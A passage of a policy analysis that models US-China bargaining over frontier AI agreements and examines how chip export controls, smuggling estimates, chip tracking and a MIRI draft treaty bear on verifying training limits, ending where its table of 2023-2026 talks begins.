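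*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that small changes in the US lead, which it puts at about seven months, may greatly affect willingness to sign. It then assumes that the governments would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump's view is very different. He told leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was almost completely good.

It is just as uncertain how much the loser would lose. Mateusz argues in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the United States might gain a privileged bargaining position through AI and still have to compromise. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it did not achieve its aims in any of those wars. If the loser of an AI race keeps its independence and much of its wealth, both governments have less reason to insist on winning.

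Two of the arguments for a lead are also in some tension. Advocates say that a large lead would let the United States slow down for safety and so lower the risk of disaster without a deal. That would be good in itself, but it would leave less for a deal to achieve. If a lead of p = 0.8 also reduced the risk from 30 to 10 percent, racing would be worth 72 points to the United States, which would then gain 5 points from an agreement instead of 15.

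### How distrust changes the result

Let q be China's estimate of the chance that the United States will break the deal and leave China with nothing. China signs only if its share, multiplied by 1 − q, is worth more than racing. When the countries are level, China signs if 50 × (1 − q) is greater than 35, which means q must be below 0.30. At p = 0.8, it signs if 29 × (1 − q) is greater than 14, which means q must be below about 0.52. The same calculation applies to Washington's estimate of the chance that China will cheat.

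| p | Value of racing (US / China) | Shares under a deal (US / China) | China signs if q is below | The US signs if its own estimate of cheating is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 35 / 35 | 50 / 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 42 / 28 | 57 / 43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 49 / 21 | 64 / 36 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 56 / 14 | 71 / 29 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 63 / 7 | 78 / 22 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

If China is far behind, it can accept a riskier deal because it has less to lose. This is the model's best support for the view that a US lead makes China more willing to agree. But the United States has more to lose as its lead grows, so it needs stronger proof that China is complying.

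Chip controls probably raise both p and q, so their effect on a deal depends on where the two countries start. Suppose they are level and China's q is 0.2, low enough for it to sign. If controls raise p to 0.8 and q to 0.4, China still signs, but on worse terms. If they raise q to 0.6, China refuses, and the controls have prevented a deal. If China's q instead starts at 0.4, it refuses a deal between equals, but controls that raise p to 0.8 and q only to 0.5 make a deal possible. Critics and supporters of the controls could therefore both be reasoning correctly from different guesses about how much Beijing distrusted Washington to begin with.

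The supporters' version depends on the United States sharing the gains from a deal equally. The more the United States uses its lead to get better terms for itself, the less it can use that lead to overcome China's distrust. If it claimed a share in proportion to its strength, the split at p = 0.8 would be 80/20, and China would sign only if q were below 0.30, the same limit as when the two countries were level. The lead would do nothing to offset distrust, and any distrust that came with it would make a deal less likely. If the United States instead gave China the whole gain, China would get 44 points and sign with q as high as 0.68.

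The two governments can also lower q through the design of the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model of a race between two blocs to look for the type of agreement under which cheating would least increase a bloc's chance of winning. A deal should survive more suspicion if cheating gains little than if a few months of secret work could decide the race.

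Distrust hardly matters for some agreements. An incident warning channel might cut the risk of disaster by only a percentage point or two, but if the United States fails to send a warning, China still gets roughly what it would from racing without the channel. Distrust matters most for verified limits on training and for a halt, where a country that keeps its word can fall behind one that cheats.

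### Which side gains by waiting

A country that expects to catch up may prefer to negotiate later. At p = 0.8, a deal gives China 29 points. If China expects to be level in two years, it can hope for 50 points then, so it should wait unless it thinks the chance of a disaster or an American victory in the meantime is above 42 percent. If China instead expects p to rise to 0.9, it should sign at once, because its share will fall to 22. The United States then has a reason to hold out, since its share would rise from 71 to 78, but it should do so only if it thinks the chance of something going badly wrong during the delay is below about 9 percent.

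Whether the gap is growing or shrinking may therefore matter more than its size, and American experts disagree about which is happening. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the chip controls had left China only six months behind. He added that his colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, argues in reply that the chip shortage will hurt China more as AI needs more compute, so the American lead will widen. If McGuire is right and Beijing agrees with him, China should be eager for a deal soon. But its reluctance to buy the H200, a chip it could use immediately, looks more like a sign that the government expects China's own industry to improve.

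Delay also affects an agreement after both countries have signed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower cheats while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need its ideas catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A lead in compute therefore gives the leader more time to discover cheating and respond.

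A larger lead can also weaken the agreement. In Gan's main example, each side would end up with half the control over AI if the agreement failed and both raced. The pause can then last almost 19 months before monitoring is no longer worthwhile. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the pause could last only 11 months. At 60 percent, it could last three months.

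Chips and data centres continue to accumulate during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, even though neither side's AI has improved. The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The useful result is that a visible lead in models can stay constant while the time to respond to cheating runs out.

### Fearon's commitment problem

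China may refuse a deal even if it does not doubt American motives. Aschenbrenner's version of the commitment problem was about secret cheating, but Fearon's account also covers cases where one side grows strong enough to openly demand better terms.

Suppose the United States and China are level and sign an equal deal, but both know that the United States will soon reach p = 0.8. It could then threaten to leave the deal and race, and use that threat to renegotiate the split to 71/29. China would get 50 points in the short run and 29 in the long run. It can get 35 by racing at once, while it is still level, so it races unless the equal terms would last long enough. Both countries would have done better if the United States could have bound itself to the original terms, but no court or police force can hold a great power to its promise.

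Fearon was writing about preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. He argued that such a state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the balance has shifted, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there whatever it had promised. Fearon did not think this fear caused the war on its own, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

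In Fearon's account both sides understand each other perfectly, whereas in Jervis's spiral model each side misjudges the other's intentions. If Fearon's account fits the US-China case, friendlier language will not help, because China would expect even a well-meaning American government to use the power it had. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power cause several kinds of commitment problem. A steady lead, even a big one, is therefore less of an obstacle to agreement than one that is growing fast.

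Superintelligence could produce the most extreme shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this shift and notes that countries normally keep treaties partly because others would punish them for cheating. By definition, nobody could meaningfully punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay gives a more than 50% chance that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise to leave China alone after winning is therefore weak, because China might have no meaningful way to punish the US for breaking it.

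Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers how the United States might make that promise believable. It could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint. China would also need a way to check what American developers had trained their systems to do, which is harder than counting chips.

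Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let rivals take compensating gains to give them less reason to attack. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for the United States to cap its own computing power or let China have more. Advocates of a lead want the opposite, at least until America's advantage is secure. The advantage may be worth having, but while it is growing quickly, it gives Beijing a reason to reject the kind of deal that advocates say it will produce.

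### What the model leaves out

Both governments in the model know p, but real governments would have to guess. If each gives itself a 75 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 52.5 points, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon describes a case like this before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were confident of victory and saw no need to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew more about their own army than the Russians did, but they could not prove its quality without giving away how they planned to use it.

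AI developers have the same difficulty. A secret lead gives no bargaining power, because the other side does not know about it. To reveal the lead, a developer has to release or demonstrate a model, which shows competitors what is possible and may help them copy it. Experts also disagree over whether China is level with the US or eight months behind, so each government can believe the more flattering estimate.

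China could also turn to sabotage instead of signing a deal or racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have argued that great powers will sabotage a rival's AI projects before they let it build superintelligence alone. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if America did so, a 60 percent chance that China would respond with sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that America would back down. Multiplying these personal judgements gives roughly a one in four chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, delays AI by at least six months. If sabotage is a realistic option, China's disagreement payoff is higher than its position in the race suggests, so an American lead provides less leverage. Sabotage would also increase the danger of war, which gives both sides more to gain from a deal.

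Delaney also thinks China may expect to copy American advances quickly enough that nobody gains a decisive lead. In that case, China would have less reason to attack or to accept poor terms.

The model also leaves out domestic politics. An agreement that benefits the United States as a whole may still cause a company to lose its best product or a senator to lose an election, and either may be able to block it. The model has only two countries and one decision, whereas Washington and Beijing bargain over Taiwan, tariffs and minerals at the same time. They can therefore trade concessions on AI for concessions elsewhere, but an AI deal can also fail because of an unrelated dispute.

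### The case for keeping chip controls out of AI talks

The most obvious trade would be to give China more chips in return for safety commitments. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls this "chips for safety" and urges Washington to reject it, as it did in 2024. Singer, who works on China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks offering chips has become less necessary because China is now more worried about extreme risks and so has its own reasons to discuss safety. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said its results were similar to his company's.

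MacCarthy and Schonander make the fullest case for separation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, July 2026). They argue that the new AI dialogue should consist of regular meetings where technical experts from both governments explain how they test models and reduce dangers, rather than a negotiation. The meetings would at first cover only cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

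They take the principle of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie scholar. Each country adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is sensible, whatever the other does. Their example is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway.

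MacCarthy and Schonander apply the separation to both countries. China would not use the talks to get more chips, and the United States would not use them to hold back Chinese AI or to press Chinese companies to stop releasing open models. Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor attempt to weaken its industry. Their proposal therefore limits what Washington can seek, as well as letting it avoid discussing its own controls.

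Supporters of strict controls can accept the arrangement. McGuire wants the largest possible American lead and tighter rules to preserve it, but he agrees that these would not rule out cooperation on safety and that the talks should leave export controls aside. He wants more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander, who do not want them to aim even for shared norms. He would like agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

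Parallel action has a clear advantage where trust is low. If each side would take a step regardless of what the other does, neither loses if the other cheats, and q hardly matters. Xi's call in Shenzhen for coordination on AI safety, days after the remote-access rule, suggests that the separation can survive a serious dispute. The two leaders left their quarrel over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

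MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal suits regular talks, warning channels, joint pledges and shared testing, but it offers no route to verified limits except the hope that trust will grow. A country may test its models for its own reasons, but it is unlikely to cap its training runs while its rival keeps going. Such a cap would require each side to make its restraint conditional on the other's, which MacCarthy and Schonander exclude.

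### The case for trading them

Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023 but changed his mind after an eight-day visit to China in 2026. In about 30 conversations there about AI, people raised safety without prompting, which his friends from the Biden administration had not led him to expect. He admits that the sample was small, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating.

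He would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he thinks loosening them would be worth considering if that were the "sweetener" that secured an agreement. He sees this as a small concession because the controls have slowed China without stopping it. Under the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and the most powerful models would no longer be free to download. Otherwise, he argues, criminals and terrorists will sooner or later get an open Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

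Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to hold China back, but reaches the opposite conclusion about their value in a negotiation. Either conclusion could be right, depending on how much the controls matter to each side. If they do little for American security but hurt Chinese companies a great deal, Washington should be glad to trade them away. If they have little effect on either side, China won't offer much for their removal. China's handling of the H200 suggests that it does not value finished chips very highly. It might offer more for access to chipmaking equipment, which would help it become independent, but for the same reason Washington would be least willing to lift those controls.

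Unlike most other concessions, chips delivered to China stay there even if the United States later breaks its word. If p is again 0.8 and China is so distrustful that q is 0.6, its promised share of 29 points is worth only 11.6 to it, less than the 14 it expects from racing. To close that gap with promises alone, Washington would have to raise the share to 35, because China would discount the extra points too. Goods delivered in advance would close it with just 2.4 points, because China would not discount them. Delivering chips early is therefore an efficient way to reassure China.

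It is also a risk for the United States, because chips bring power as well as profit. Fearon describes a similar difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use the stronger position to demand more, and the two countries went to war. If chip sales reduced p from 0.8 to 0.7 and the safety deal then collapsed, the race would be worth 49 points to the United States instead of 56, and China could ask for better terms next time.

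Fearon adds that such a problem leads to war only if the parties cannot divide the territory into small enough pieces. Chip exports are easy to divide, because Washington could license a few thousand chips at a time and stop if China broke its side of the bargain. It could also offer China remote access to chips in other countries, and that access could be cut off almost at once. But the easier a concession is to withdraw, the less it reassures China. A negotiator would have to choose how much of the risk each side should carry, and could make the batches larger as trust improved.

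The size of the American demand matters too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, applies three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the country restricting it does, it must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. The essay argues that US trade pressure met none of these conditions, because China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, firms could reroute their trade, and Beijing would not accept permanent American dominance. A request to test models before release would come closer to meeting the third condition, but it would not change the first two, which are getting harder to meet as China makes more of its own chips.

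### Why a permanent control is hard to offer

Washington has mostly justified the chip controls by the danger that China's armed forces will use American technology. A promise by Chinese companies to test their models would not reduce that danger. If the United States relaxed the controls in return, it would be admitting either that the military threat was never the main reason for them or that it was willing to accept the threat in exchange for something else. The think tank FDD (2025) raised a similar objection when Trump allowed H200 sales for a quarter of the revenue, warning that the deal would strengthen China's military and endanger the future of the controls. Safety commitments would be more useful than revenue, but the same critics would oppose a deal for them.

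A control that can never be lifted also gives China no reason to behave differently, because the United States cannot offer to lift it as a reward. It may still help the United States by keeping p high, and so improve the terms of any deal. Advocates who want to deny China chips for as long as possible but also call the controls leverage need to say which restrictions they would remove, and in exchange for what. Amodei comes closest to doing this. His coalition would share chips with countries that meet its standards, but Beijing could hardly accept the standard against AI-powered repression.

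Congress may limit the president's ability to bargain with export controls. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills, and some members want to write strict limits on sales to China into law. The president could still use any discretion over licences that a statute allowed, but he could not trade away the statute itself. He could trade away controls that rest on his decision alone, but they are so easy to restore that China has little reason to concede much for their removal.

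New or planned restrictions are easier to trade, as the truce of October 2025 showed. The United States could similarly promise not to tighten the remote-access rule as long as China met a safety commitment. The risk is that both governments learn to create restrictions just so they can trade them away for concessions.

The case for keeping agreements separate from chip controls is stronger for those within reach in late 2026. A warning channel or an exchange of testing methods would benefit both countries without further concessions, and if it were tied to chips, a dispute over export licences could end it. Verified limits on training could not be separated in this way, because a limit on computing power would determine how many advanced chips each country could use and for what. Negotiators would therefore also have to decide what the United States would sell to China.

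## What chip controls could contribute to enforcing an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to cap their training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying and a way to respond if it wasn't. Supporters of chip controls argue that American influence over the chip supply could provide both. That influence would help a great deal with finding chips made outside China, but it is less useful as a punishment because Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell.

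### Finding chips, checking their use and punishing cheating

Enforcing an agreement would start with counting advanced chips. A few factories in friendly countries make most of them, so a government that can see those factories' records knows roughly how many exist. Export licences show who bought the chips, and tracking could show whether they stayed where the buyer said they would.

Inspectors could know where chips are without knowing what they are used for, because the same data centre can answer users' questions (inference) one week and train a new model the next. To find out, they would have to examine the data centre's power use, network traffic or records. Export controls contribute little to this, except that a seller can make inspection a condition of sale.

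A country that broke the agreement could lose access to new chips, remote use of chips abroad, and the equipment to make its own. Losing remote access would hurt it almost immediately, but a ban on new chips would take much longer to have an effect because the chips already delivered would keep working for years. If a secret project needed only six months to gain a decisive lead, the threat of a ban might deter it, but imposing the ban after the project had started could not stop it.

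A threat to cut off chip sales also works only if China has purchases to lose. China now makes few legal chip purchases, so the United States would first have to sell it chips, or promise to do so as part of the deal.

### A draft treaty built on chip counts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put most of these mechanisms into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group best known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, but a looser cap would need many of the same mechanisms.

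The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval in advance, and smaller runs don't. To enforce these limits, the draft measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", or multiples of the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone with a linked cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft sets the threshold at 16 partly because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24.

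Each government would have 120 days to find and register the clusters on its territory, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve each medium-sized training run in writing. Either country's officials could therefore stop a run in the other's data centres. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

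One of the simpler checks is to inspect the cables between chips, which an inspector can do without reading any code. Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so if only slow cables connect them, they can run existing models but cannot train large new ones.

These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. The table shows the authors' judgements about finding hidden clusters and the time each cluster would need to break a limit, based on their assumptions about chip speed. It adds a looser limit of 10^26 operations, the level where China's proposed export rules would begin to restrict a model's core technology.

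| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Could the other side find it? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Its owner need not declare it | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster that intelligence agencies might well miss could exceed the strict limit in less than two weeks, but would need three years to exceed the looser one. A cluster that could exceed the looser limit in a few months would probably be large enough to find. A cap close to the current frontier is therefore much easier to verify than MIRI's halt.

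A looser cap also offers less safety, and its protection would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that pace, a developer could match an earlier model after three years with a twenty-seventh of the computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, though such research would be much harder to police than data centres.

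### What the draft asks of export controls

American export rules target China, whereas the MIRI draft would put China in charge alongside the United States. An executive council, initially made up of only those two countries, would appoint the head of the technical body that runs inspections, and either country could veto that body's decisions.

The draft aims its export controls at countries that don't join. Sales of AI chips to them would face a presumption of denial, the standard the US Commerce Department now applies to the strongest chips for China, while sales between members would have a presumption of approval. If China joined, it would gain access to chips that Washington now denies it. It would lose that access if it left, which provides the missing penalty.

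The proposal is stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then leave with the ability to make chips for years. Every council member would have to approve each transfer. The United States could still keep ASML's best machines out of China, but as written the rule would also let China block a new machine for an Intel factory in Arizona. Congress would be very unlikely to accept that.

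Inspectors would need access to Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan could not easily join the agreement as a state because Beijing claims the island. One proposal is to copy Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects its nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Any new council decision would need both members' consent, so neither could rely on the council to punish the other. The draft expects the two countries to run parallel efforts to verify and enforce compliance, with penalties that start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project. American influence over the chip supply would remain useful because it would give Washington a penalty it could impose by itself.

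Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. It therefore would not need the United States to keep denying China chips. It would still need the licensing offices, sales records, cooperation of allies and concentrated supply chain, which supporters of the controls often defend together with that denial. All of these could survive if China became an approved buyer.

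### How many AI chips China can make

The enforcement argument gets weaker as China's own chip industry grows. When SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes a processor for Huawei, no foreign supplier has a record of the sale. An American ban would also have little effect on a company that buys only Chinese chips. Critics say the controls speed up the industry's growth and so destroy their own value.

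Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, Epoch AI estimates in a report on Huawei's plans. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, so the researchers worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 with slower memory that is easier to get than high-bandwidth memory
- 430,000 with stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory and more that smugglers brought in during 2025
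- 240,000 with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with other smuggled memory

They then adjusted for the speed of each chip. Huawei's output came to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. That figure reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of their uncertainty range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, the figure could stay at around 1 percent through 2028.

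In an earlier comparison of the two companies' published plans, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about China, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production to Huawei. But a die is only the part of the chip that does the calculations, and it is of limited use for AI without fast memory. Epoch's estimate is the better guide to 2026, while SemiAnalysis's shows how quickly output could rise if China solved its memory problem.

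Neither company is its country's only AI chip designer. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is also likely to gain a larger share of the Chinese market. In the US, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

The 4 percent figure matters a great deal in a race, but it is less reassuring for treaty enforcement, because China could be too far behind to win and still have more than enough chips to cheat. Huawei's 2026 output alone would fill 88 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each able to exceed MIRI's training limit in little over a day. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories, which only Beijing can give them.

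### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told the company's 2025 conference that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. This is the most direct evidence for the critics, though Xu also had a commercial interest in promoting Huawei's products. The pressure on Huawei began before the broad controls of October 2022, since American sanctions cut it off from TSMC in 2020 (Caixin Global, 2025). In The Cairo Review, Triolo cites Huawei's work on the whole Chinese supply chain as evidence that China is hard to slow down.

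Supporters reply that China adopted a policy of self-reliance years before the controls. Anthropic adds that Chinese chipmakers still need foreign equipment despite years of state funding. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency, though this is weak evidence because the executive wanted the chips.

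Beijing's conduct in 2025 is better evidence, because the Chinese government was evidently willing to create demand for domestic chips when American policy did not. Washington had reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that summer. In September, China's internet regulator ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

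Controls on chips probably help Chinese chipmakers, while controls on equipment probably hold them back. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, some that would have preferred its chips buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei more money to develop better ones. Huawei and SMIC make fewer and slower chips if they cannot buy advanced machines or memory. On balance, the evidence suggests that self-sufficiency was already Chinese policy, and that the controls made it more urgent but have so far held back Chinese chip production more than they have helped it.

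China could need foreign chips less after 2030. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then, and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips in 2030 to get around its lack of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. An agreement could therefore still make use of China's need for foreign chips in the next few years, but perhaps not by the mid-2030s.

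### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody outside China knows how many AI chips it has, in large part because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the chips in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. That gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to handle, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but the first depends on a guess that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light.

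Two alleged schemes account for most of the known chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive the month before, testified to Congress in early December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws.

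Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips. Some of those projects were only plans, so they are better evidence of demand than of chips already in place.

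The main problem for a treaty is the width of Epoch's range. Its high and low ends differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 clusters of 10,000. The Chinese government could probably narrow the range, because selling these chips is legal in China and their owners have less to fear from officials there. But an honest declaration would give American prosecutors evidence about who smuggled which chips, so negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips that China declared.

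Export controls leave China with fewer chips but make those it has harder to count. Epoch notes that tighter rules in October 2023 and April 2025 made smuggling more attractive. A legally sold H200 has a known buyer, while a smuggled one may have passed through several shell companies.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years.

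Two ChinaTalk analysts have tried to estimate all the computing power that China uses. One counted shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, inferred 2.8 million from the work that Chinese AI companies do. The second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

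Rented chips are easier to monitor than smuggled ones. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia or Japan knows the customer and can measure how heavily the chips are used, and the local government can let inspectors in. The first analyst argued that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme because it cannot otherwise tell how China uses this computing power. Tang reports that the remote-access rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, which partly meets that need. But if the Commerce Department refuses most of the licences, Chinese companies will have more reason to use chips inside China, where no foreign government can count them.

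### Why China resists American tracking

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a law to track exported chips. It would have the Commerce Department require on-site inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. In the last method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.

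The chip industry has given different answers in public and in private about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip restrictions that lawmakers want in the act.

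*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and a treaty with scheduled inspections would have the same weakness. According to the passages Rehman quotes, the bill covers chips in foreign countries and requires a mechanism that reveals whether someone has diverted them to "destinations of concern". A treaty would need something quite different, even if it used the same technology.

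| | Tracking to deny China chips | Tracking to verify an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips covered | American chips sold abroad | Chips in both countries, whoever made them |
| Who sees the results | American officials and the seller | Both governments |
| What counts as a violation | A restricted chip in China | An undeclared cluster or a banned training run |
| What China gets for cooperating | At most, the chips Washington agrees to sell | More chips, and inspections of American data centres |

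Beijing has objected to the kind of chip tracking that American lawmakers want. In July 2025, about two months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was ready. Nvidia's chief security officer replied that adding backdoors or kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

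The security complaint also had commercial motives. The regulators' questions came alongside an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, and both encouraged Chinese cloud companies to look for domestic chips, as Caixin Global reported that September. But if Congress required location signals in new American chips, a public law would mandate the kind of tracking that China had suspected. Chinese officials would then find it harder to accept a treaty that relied on similar devices, even if the treaty gave them the same information about American chips.

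Remote shutdown is a bigger problem because it is both the quickest penalty for cheating and the feature China has most reason to fear. The MIRI draft lists it as one possible tool and gives control to the joint council, so in principle the United States could not use it alone. China would still have to trust that an American company had not built in another way to shut down the chips. To get around this, each country could add monitoring devices of its own design to the other's data centres, after the host's engineers had taken samples apart to inspect them.

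Other methods don't rely on the chip. An inspector can count servers, read a power meter or replace a network cable without trusting Nvidia or Huawei. Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors, partly because they think current chips are too easy to tamper with for remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that secure on-chip devices would take two to five years to develop. If the two governments want such devices to replace resident inspectors, engineers will have to start work long before negotiations end.

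## What happened in US-China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI. They held one session in 2024, went more than two years without another, and resumed in September 2026. They also made a commitment about nuclear weapons and promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents, but official talks have not yet progressed to counting chips or inspecting data centres. American chip controls were in force throughout, so the record can show whether talks survived new restrictions, but there is no period without controls to compare.

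| Meeting | Result on AI | Chips | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden and Xi, California, November 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks | Xi complained about US controls, which Washington had tightened a month earlier | Talks in Geneva six months later |
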